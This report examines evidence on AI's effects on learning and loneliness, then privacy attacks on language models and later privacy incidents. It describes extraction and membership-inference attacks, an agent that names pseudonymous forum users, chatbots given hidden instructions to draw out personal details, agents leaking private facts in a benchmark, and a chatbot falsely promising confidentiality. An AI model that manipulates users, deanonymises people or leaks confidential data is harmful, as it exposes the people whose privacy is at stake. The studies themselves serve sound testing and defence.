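The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round was the first since chatbots became common, and 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part, according to the OECD (2026). The average reading score in OECD countries was 28 points lower than in 2015, a loss of about a year and a half of learning.

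AI can't have started that decline, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The proportion of students who did badly in all three subjects rose from 16% in 2022 to about 20% in 2025, but average science scores were stable over the same period.

In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Higher-performing students tend to be those who do not use AI, the OECD (2026) reports, and students who use chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts have lower science scores on average. Headlines such as The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) describe the correlation correctly, but are easy to read as claims that AI lowered the scores. Students who find long texts difficult have the most reason to ask for summaries, and they would have scored below average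 even if the summaries did them no harm.

PISA tests each student only once, so researchers can't tell who was already behind before chatbots arrived. Schleicher (2026) explains in *Insights and Interpretations* that students do not revise for PISA and that it does not count towards their grades. A fall in scores could therefore mean that students know less or that they try less hard, and AI might affect either.

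PISA is better at detecting very large effects on a whole population. If weekly use of chatbots caused losses as severe as those in the Chinese study, average science scores should have dropped noticeably by 2025. They didn't, which suggests that typical use in OECD countries was less harmful or had not yet gone on long enough. A recovery from the pandemic could also have hidden some damage.

### The Gallup survey and the direction of cause

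Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Even in a sample this large, that correlation does little to show whether using AI as a friend causes loneliness.

AI friends could make young people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others, or lonely people could be more likely to look for an AI friend. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both the loneliness and the use of AI friends.

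Young people who use AI as a friend can be much lonelier than those who don't, even if AI has not made anyone lonely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of young people are lonely, and that 55% of the lonely ones and 27.5% of the others use AI as a friend. Then 33% of all young people use it this way, and a third of these users are lonely, compared with 13% of non-users. If AI then cured the loneliness of a quarter of the lonely users, a survey would still find more loneliness among users than non-users, by 25% to 13%, even though AI had reduced it.

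The survey suggests that most young people who use AI companions also have human friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If that figure and the share who used companions both describe the whole sample, at least 26 of every 33 companion users had such a friendship.

Gallup would have to survey the same people repeatedly to learn more about whether AI friends make people lonely or lonely people seek them out. If loneliness usually came first, that would favour the second explanation, but an event such as a move could still cause both the loneliness and the later use of an AI friend. An experiment that randomly offered some people a companion, or paid some existing users to stop for a few months, would give a clearer answer.

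### National programmes and child cohorts

Governments that bring AI into schools could produce better evidence than surveys do if they plan for it. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 and offers AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. Many of the pupils who joined had sat PISA that spring, so Estonia has a good national baseline from just before the programme. But PISA won't test those pupils again, and giving the programme to a whole year group at once leaves no similar pupils to compare them with. Comparing their exam results with those of earlier year groups would have the same weakness as the Polish colonoscopy study.

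A government could avoid this by choosing at random which schools start first. For a year, the schools still waiting would be a fair comparison group, although their pupils could use chatbots at home. The government could also give every school AI and randomly vary how the AI works, for instance whether it offers hints or full answers. That would help schools choose between products, but it would not measure the total effect of AI.

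Child cohorts, which follow the same children for many years, can provide measurements from before ChatGPT. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study in the United States recruited nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10 between 2016 and 2018, and its researchers have measured their memory, attention and screen use repeatedly. If they ask about AI in enough detail, they can compare teenagers who were alike at ten and later used AI differently. But the teenagers will have chosen how to use it, and whatever led to that choice may also affect their later scores.

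A cohort of that age can't show what happens to children who encounter AI as toddlers, but Britain's Generation New Era study, which plans to follow about 30,000 children born in 2026, could. It will have no records from before AI and probably very few children who never use it, so its researchers will mostly have to compare kinds and amounts of use. "Do you use AI?" would be a poor question for either study, because a child who practises French with a chatbot would give the same answer as one who has it write her essays. Researchers also need to ask soon, because few people will remember in 2035 how they used a chatbot in 2026.

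### Testing with or without AI

Most of the studies above treat worse performance without AI as a harm. Whether it is one depends on what "ability" should mean for someone who nearly always has AI, which is a question of construct validity.

One view is that people should be tested with the tools they will really have, because a lower score without AI mostly shows that they have sensibly stopped practising a skill they no longer need. Few people regret that most of us can't navigate by the stars, and patients care whether their doctor finds a growth, not whether the doctor could have found it alone. Some philosophers go further and treat a notebook or a computer as part of the system that does a person's thinking, an idea that Riva and colleagues discuss.

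The opposing view is that people need some skills even when the tool is nearly always available. Systems fail, and people may not be able to rely on an unpractised skill in an emergency. Trattner cites research on airline pilots whose flying skills had weakened in automated cockpits, especially mental skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. Someone also has to notice when the AI is wrong. Riva and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, which suggests that people's skill still matters after they adopt a tool.

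The pocket calculator is the usual precedent, and research on it is fairly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper work. In grade 4, however, sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies and found that pupils improved when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When they were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered their skills.

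These findings suggest that a tool can do mental work without weakening its user's mind, but it is less clear how far they apply to chatbots. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the problem and decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do all of that and explain the answer. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so their users have less need to check the answers than chatbot users do. And the pupils in those studies used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, whereas a pupil can have a chatbot do her homework without a teacher involved.

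The case for testing without AI is strongest for children, who need early skills to learn later ones. A child who never learns mental arithmetic can't judge what she is missing, while an adult who gives it up knows what she is losing and can usually relearn it. A test with AI may better measure an experienced doctor's everyday work, provided it includes cases where the AI is wrong.

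## Experiments that attack privacy

Before release, developers can test whether a model has memorised personal data and how well it infers personal facts. Researchers usually run these tests as attacks, in which they try to get private information out of a system and count how often they succeed.

### Recovering memorised text

To test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. A match can be misleading, because a good model also correctly continues some passages it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that researchers should also run the test on similar text from outside the training data. They used another team's method to make Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, produce a famous line by the ice hockey player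 Wayne Gretzky. The same method also made it produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so producing the Gretzky line this way is not evidence that the model had memorised it.

Testers use passages the model was not trained on to set the threshold for claiming that it has memorised a training passage. For example, a tester who has 999 unseen passages and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would claim memorisation only if the model gives at most nine of them a probability at least as high as the training passage's. Without such a threshold, short passages cause many false alarms. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictable text.

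Good comparison text that the model was not trained on is hard to find. Newer Wikipedia entries may describe events that are missing from the training data. That alone would make the entries harder to predict, and the test would overestimate memorisation. For a telephone number, a tester could use made-up numbers in the same format.

The model may have memorised a passage that stays below the threshold, since another prompt might bring it out. Other passages meet the threshold but are practically impossible to recover. For one book, the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B was a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so producing a passage at that level would take over 30 trillion years on average at a million attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractable" only if the model has memorised it and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. Safeguards in commercial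 products do not remove the risk. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered varying amounts of text from four such products.

### Was a given record in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Whether it was can be sensitive information even if nobody can recover the record. If a clinic trained a model only on letters about its patients, anyone who learned that a letter about a particular woman was in the data would know that she was a patient there.

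Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from their training data than to other text. But an ordinary letter gets a high probability anyway, so to tell whether it was in the training data, a tester has to know what probability the model would have assigned it without training on it. The best methods estimate this by training many "reference models", some with the letter and some without.

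In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models, all much smaller than today's leading models, to test an attack that predicts whether a record was in a model's training data. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Under realistic training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, though it reached 0.8 when a model went through the same data ten times. Of the 1,000 records the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not. For many individual records the prediction was close to random, and could change if the researchers trained the model on the same data in a different order.

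Calibrating such a test for a large commercial model is harder still. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack, and training even one model of commercial size is usually too expensive for researchers. Some methods avoid this expense by doing without reference models, but *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often mistake unseen text for training text. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for such methods, but their unseen text dated from after the model's training, so a method could do well by recognising newer topics. In fairer comparisons, these methods often barely beat guessing.

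A developer can't use one kind of test in place of the other. Of the 1,000 records above, the attack correctly identified 713, but Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of them. Extracting even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Differential privacy

A failed attack shows only that one method failed. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn about a single record from the trained model, even with methods nobody has invented yet.

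Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers enforce this limit by capping how much each record can change the model during training and adding random noise.

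*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a small language model that Google trained this way, with an *ε* of 2 and a *δ* of about one in nine billion. Since *e*² is about 7.4, including a passage can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, if we ignore *δ*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data. Nothing she learns from the model can justify raising her estimate above about 7%. If she starts at 50%, the limit is 88%. With an *ε* of 10, a 1% suspicion could rise to 99.6%, so users learn very little from a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving *ε*.

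The protection also depends on what counts as one record. In *VaultGemma*, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies together, *ε* is in effect 14 and the factor is over a million. The guarantee therefore protects a person much less if their name and address appear on many pages.

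Google tested VaultGemma, its privately trained model, on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. It detected some in every ordinary Gemma model it tested for comparison. Private training also made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40%. Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

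Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the model. It applies only during training, so it does not protect what users later type into the chatbot. It also does not prevent inference from other data. For example, a differentially private model can still learn that drivers in Melbourne make an unusual manoeuvre called a hook turn, because thousands of pages mention it and no single page matters much. If a man then complains online about waiting to make a hook turn, the model can guess where he lives, even if its training data contained nothing about him.

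### Guessing personal attributes

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of how well language models guess personal attributes from ordinary text. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They read the comments and recorded up to eight attributes per user, such as age, income and place of birth. They then gave nine models the same comments and asked for three guesses per attribute.

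GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%. It was right about sex 98% of the time and about income 63% of the time. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because the tool left in clues such as local expressions.

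These figures measure accuracy on selected cases, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and scored only attributes they were fairly sure about. The study therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be right about a typical user, or how often it would confidently guess wrong about someone who had revealed nothing. The correct answers also came from the researchers rather than the users, so if a man had pretended to be a woman, a guess of "female" could have been marked correct.

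Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that had secret instructions to find out a user's age, sex and location during friendly conversation. It guessed correctly 59% of the time. The users were simulated and were told not to reveal these facts. The experiment therefore shows what a malicious chatbot could try, but real people might be more careful than the simulated users, or much less so.

### Identifying pseudonymous accounts

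In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can go beyond learning someone's city and job to finding out his name. They report precision, the share of the AI's identifications that are correct, and recall, the proportion it correctly identifies of all the people it could have identified. An attacker can raise precision by naming only the people he is surest about, but this lowers recall.

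In one experiment, an AI agent with web search tried to name 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly named 226 people, a recall of 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

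Larger experiments used a fixed list of candidates instead of the open web. The table shows recall at 99% precision, with an older statistical method for comparison:

| Task | People to find | Candidates | Recall with AI | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a person's comments in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
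| Match a person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The film experiment also shows that people become easier to identify as they make more small disclosures. At 90% precision, the AI matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Recall is probably lower for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile may not have cared much about anonymity, and that two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts. Their closest test of people who expected anonymity used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. The agent offered names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they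 could not fully verify them.

Precision can also be lower outside the experiment. Everyone in the table had a match among the candidates, but a real attacker often searches for people who aren't on his list. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their attack would still have 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but their data can't support this. They tested 5,000 people without a match, and the estimate requires that the attack wrongly named none of them. But zero errors in 5,000 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%.

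### An ability to infer is not yet a harm

The inference experiments measure how often an attack succeeds when somebody tries it. The harm also depends on how many people try, whom they target and what they do with the answer. Working out that someone lives in Melbourne would probably not harm most people, but it could endanger a woman who has moved there to escape a violent partner. The experiments count either case as one correct guess. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if an employer punishes someone for a post that another person wrote.

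The strongest reason to expect more harm is that inferring personal attributes has become cheaper. Staab and colleagues estimate that models do it at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in a fraction of the time. A stalker can now spend a few dollars to profile a neighbour, where an investigator might once have spent hours on one important target. This makes an increase in attacks plausible, but researchers would have to find actual cases to show that attacks have increased.

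For *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), researchers asked 60 people to rate imagined invasions of privacy, and the participants considered all 16 types of personal information at least somewhat sensitive. Their answers are evidence that people would object to profiling, but not that it has harmed them.

### Testing whether an agent shares appropriately

An AI agent that handles someone's email and documents needs access to many private facts. Testers therefore have to check whether it shares them appropriately. Many judge this by contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

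*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a manager an update on job applicants. The files include a note about one applicant's minor criminal conviction, which the manager has no right to see. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra put the note in the email.

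The agents completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, but leaked something in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software. The same model leaked in 43.6% of tasks with different software, so testing a model alone is not enough. Over five attempts at each task, the best agent leaked at least once in 46% of tasks. Models had done much better on ImpactBench's privacy metrics, which cover what they say in conversation.

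Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, and had an AI model word the requests to tempt agents into sharing too much, so the rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Comparisons between types of information are more useful. Agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem better at recognising data that looks secret than at noticing when ordinary facts are going to the wrong person.

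### Who decides what counts as a leak?

To score an agent, the test writer must first decide what the agent may tell whom. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), test writers have taken these norms from legislation or from surveys in which people judge invented situations. Guo and colleagues used three checks to decide which information to protect. The information had to belong to one of 39 types. A language model then played three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and all three had to object to sharing it. Finally, a model checked that a privacy law or regulation prohibited the disclosure.

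This procedure makes scoring fairly reliable, but it removes the cases that people are most likely to dispute. It also relies on one model to represent how three kinds of people think. A human annotator agreed with 94.3% of the "protected" labels in a sample. The disagreements included some hotel guests' preferences, which the annotator thought staff could reasonably learn because this might improve the service. Preferences were also the type of information that agents "leaked" most, so that 84.7% may include sharing that some people would welcome.

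People disagree more when researchers ask them directly whether a message leaks sensitive information. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged messages written by AI agents, and two people agreed 78.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. This may understate the disagreement, because the researchers used only pairs of messages in which three AI judges had all found a leak in at least one. It is much easier to check whether an agent shared a fact than to decide whether it should have. Once Guo and colleagues had fixed the norms, their AI judge and a human agreed on whether an agent had broken them in 92% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.83.

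Asking a language model to set privacy norms hides people's disagreement about them without resolving it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people to rate how private 250 texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.39 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models matched the average rating well but individual ratings much less well. For example, if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average but none of the individual ratings.

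Labels written by a model can also reflect norms that many people would reject. Tamber and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to recreate the unpublished labels of an earlier benchmark. One label marked the fact that an employee had missed no work since becoming sober as necessary for her performance review. An assistant scored against that label would do better by revealing her past addiction. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue more generally that researchers have used contextual integrity without following its basic principles and overlooked how much a prompt's wording can affect results.

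Test writers could keep the disputed cases and report them separately, with the share of people who object to each disclosure. They could also give agents credit for asking the user before sharing something doubtful. But the privacy at stake is often someone else's. In the hiring example, the agent would ask the recruiter without the applicant ever knowing.

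## Privacy harms that appear only in use

Privacy attacks measure what somebody could find out with a model. Whether a private conversation reaches the wrong person also depends on what users, companies and courts do, often long after release.

### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT has a "share" button that copies a conversation to a web page so the user can send someone the link. In 2025, OpenAI added a checkbox that let search engines list the page. That July, a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, according to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* In some, people described addiction, abuse or their sex lives in enough detail to identify themselves.

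ChatGPT users had to choose a chat and then tick a box before it could show up on Google, as OpenAI pointed out in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. OpenAI still withdrew the feature because it made accidental sharing too easy. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had also listed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, whose share button came with no warning. In July 2026, a web search turned up chats with Anthropic's Claude, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The chats soon stopped appearing in that search, but many of the pages stayed open to anyone with the link, according to Nolan (2026) in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*.

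No test of the model could have revealed this, because its replies were the same whether one person read them or thousands did. The harm depended on who would press the share button, what they thought it did and which pages Google would list. OpenAI could have learned some of this by testing the product, for example by asking 20 people to share a chat and then say who could read it. Two years earlier, researchers had asked ChatGPT users almost the same question in interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023).

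The first count was also far too low. A researcher later collected almost 100,000 of the ChatGPT conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Some contained confidential contracts or discussed relationship problems, but many were requests for LinkedIn posts, so the number of exposed pages is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

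### A court order to keep deleted chats

When a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erased its own copy within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep the chats it would otherwise have erased. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT but not the Enterprise and Edu versions sold to companies and universities. OpenAI explained the order to users in early June, so for about three weeks most people who deleted a chat about an illness or an affair would not have known that the company was keeping it.

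The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. He noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Under contextual integrity, that is not enough to justify the disclosure, because someone who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation. But the publishers needed evidence for their case, the lawyers had to keep the chats confidential, and no user is publicly known to have been harmed.

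A tester who checked in April 2025 whether ChatGPT erased deleted chats could have found that it did. By June that finding would have been wrong because of a judge's ruling in a lawsuit the tester had no part in, although nobody had changed the model. OpenAI could foresee that something like this might happen, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users in July that a court could compel the company to hand over their chats, Fast Company reported. The company could have reduced the risk by storing less, but it could not have tested for the ruling.

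### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, including therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice court filing that says the platform then had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent about two hours a day on it. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing without their permission. When two consumer groups tested a "therapist" chatbot, it said that whatever they told it "stays just between you and me", according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

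The company behind Character.AI planned to auction the platform along with its users' chats, and 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026). Some users had written about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and, if the company had flagged the user, a risk score. The attorneys general complained that the proposed terms did not limit how a buyer could use the data or require the buyer to delete chats on request.

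Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information for money, but the policy allowed it to transfer that information if the business was sold. Smalley reports that the company updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. Such clauses are common. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the company had warned customers of a possible sale in every version of its privacy statement since 2007.

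Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data would move with the platform, except for under-18s' accounts and associated data. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

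Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits people who still use the platform, but hardly helps someone who left two years ago. The exception for minors is also narrower than it looks, since it presumably relies on the ages users gave and may not cover what a 19-year-old wrote at 16.

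A test of the model could catch a chatbot that falsely promises confidentiality, as the consumer groups' test did, but it could not have revealed who would later own the conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the winning bidder was set up on 13 November 2026, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The company therefore did not exist when users typed most of the chats it is due to receive.

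### How much people tell chatbots

How much damage a leak, court order or sale can do depends on what people have confided. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025. Of those who had used AI companions, 24% said they had shared personal information such as their name, location or secrets. The true figure may well be higher, because people forget small disclosures or don't think of them as personal.

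*Trust No Bot* (2024) sorted 5,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models by task and by the sensitive topics in them. Personal identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste a whole letter or file without removing the names. The users had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations, so they may have been less concerned about privacy than most people, or more careful about what they typed.

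People also disclose more when they think no human is listening. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had 239 adults talk to an on-screen interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed more sadness. A chatbot gives the same impression of privacy even if the company behind it stores the whole conversation.

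The way a chatbot talks can also affect how much people disclose. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to ones with hidden instructions to draw out personal details. The chatbots with hidden instructions obtained significantly more. The most effective ones offered sympathy and relevant stories, and people did not find them especially risky. This is better evidence than Staab and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, but some participants may have invented details, and one conversation can't show what people confide after six months. Few companies would give a chatbot such instructions, but a chatbot made warm and curious for other reasons may have some of the same effect.

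It is less clear how well design can make people more careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers built privacy tools into a chatbot and interviewed students who used it. Afterwards, six of them described ways outsiders might access their data. To find out whether such tools work, researchers would have to give them to a randomly chosen group of users and compare how much that group and a group without the tools disclose over several months.

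### People who never used the system

Much of what users disclose is about other people. A mother might ask Character.AI how to help her nine-year-old son, who has stopped eating. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s, but these chats are in the mother's account, so they would presumably go to the buyer.

The network equipment company Cisco surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries for its *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study*, and 45% said they had entered information about employees into generative AI tools. Their job is to protect such information, so the figure could be higher among other office workers, although those workers also handle fewer personnel files.

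Sometimes no user is involved. The American airline Spirit Airlines went bankrupt in 2025 and later auctioned its data. Google won with a $10 million bid, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* and the court filings it cites, which label the lot "Deidentified Data". Smalley describes it as employees' personal data that Google wants for training models, and reports that several members of Congress had raised concerns about the deal, which was still pending in October 2026. The employees had given the airline this information so that they could work there. Removing names may protect them somewhat, but AI has made it easier to work out who wrote or did something.

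Third parties whom users mention in chats are also difficult to study. A survey of users leaves them out, and asking non-users would not help much because non-users don't know who has mentioned them. Researchers could count how often other people appear in a sample of chats, but to learn what happened to those people afterwards, they would have to identify and contact them, which would intrude further on their privacy.

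### Why nobody can count the harm

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove sort privacy harms into seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination, harm to relationships and loss of autonomy. If a man's chat about suicidal thoughts leaked, he could suffer several of these. His colleagues might avoid him, an employer might reject him, and he might stop asking for help. Only the lost job would have an obvious monetary value, and he would probably never find out why he didn't get it.

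People can't report a harm they don't know about. According to Nolan, two people whose Grok chats were on Google didn't know until a Forbes reporter contacted them. Reading the privacy policy might not help either. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites audits in which only 5.8% of third-party ChatGPT add-ons disclosed in their privacy policies what they collected.

Combining small disclosures can also cause harm, and it is then hard to say which disclosure was to blame. Suppose a man lives in a city of 100,000 people, where one resident in 500 does his job and one in 1,000 has his illness. About 200 people share his job and about 100 share his illness, but if the two are unrelated, the expected number with both is 0.2. Anyone who learns his city, job and illness can probably identify him. If he told each fact to a different company's chatbot, no company exposed him by itself, and a regulator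 who examined each company separately might find nothing wrong.

Courts and official statistics record financial losses better than the exposure of private information. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, but no comparable total exists for secrets that reached the wrong person. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332 had suffered no "concrete harm" because their false reports had stayed in the bureau's files.

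Citron and Solove think that courts should not always require proof of harm, particularly when a lawsuit is meant to deter companies. Otherwise, a company that does a little damage to each of ten million people may pay nothing. Others worry that companies would owe enormous sums for mistakes that hurt nobody. The same disagreement affects how harm is measured. Counting exposed chats overstates the harm because it includes harmless LinkedIn posts, and counting successful lawsuits understates it because nearly everyone who was harmed is left out.

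### People who say less

A question that someone is afraid to ask leaves no record, unlike exposure. Citron and Solove call this self-censorship a chilling effect and class it as a loss of autonomy. Researchers can't count the questions people never asked, but they can look for a sudden drop in questions when people learn they are being watched.

The best-known natural experiment of this kind began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency collected. The timing was unrelated to what people wanted to read. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations. Views had been rising, but they fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then kept declining. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop. Marthews and Tucker (2017),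 in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in 41 countries and found the largest falls for terms that people rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to get them into trouble with the government.

These results are fairly good evidence that surveillance makes some people avoid lawful reading. But interest in terrorism also depends on the news, and researchers with only monthly totals can't tell whether readers gave up or went to another website. The studies also measure a response to sudden publicity. Someone who had always assumed that others were watching would not have changed her behaviour in June 2013, so the studies would not detect any effect on her.

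Effects over decades are harder to isolate. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders, because the secret police recruited more informers in some districts than in others. People in the more heavily watched counties still trusted others less after reunification. A secret police force that could imprison people is very different from a chatbot company, so the size of the effect does not apply to chatbots. The same method might work for them if companies or countries adopt different rules on who may read chats.

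The court order requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations created a possible natural experiment, because it exempted some customers. OpenAI could check whether questions about illness or sex fell more in June 2025 among consumers than among users of the exempt versions. The comparison would be imperfect, since university terms end around then and few people discuss their sex lives on an employer's account. It would also require classifying private conversations, which itself intrudes on privacy.

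Even a clear drop in how much people tell a chatbot would need interpretation. Some people may have moved to another chatbot or talked to a friend instead. And if a company is likely to sell its records, telling it less is sensible.

### Norms that change

The hardest effect to measure is a change in what people regard as a violation of privacy. Smalley reports that the Justice Department wanted an independent expert to check that the sale of Character.AI respected "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) says the court appointed someone to review the sale. If such sales became common, users might no longer reasonably expect privacy, and that standard would stop protecting them.

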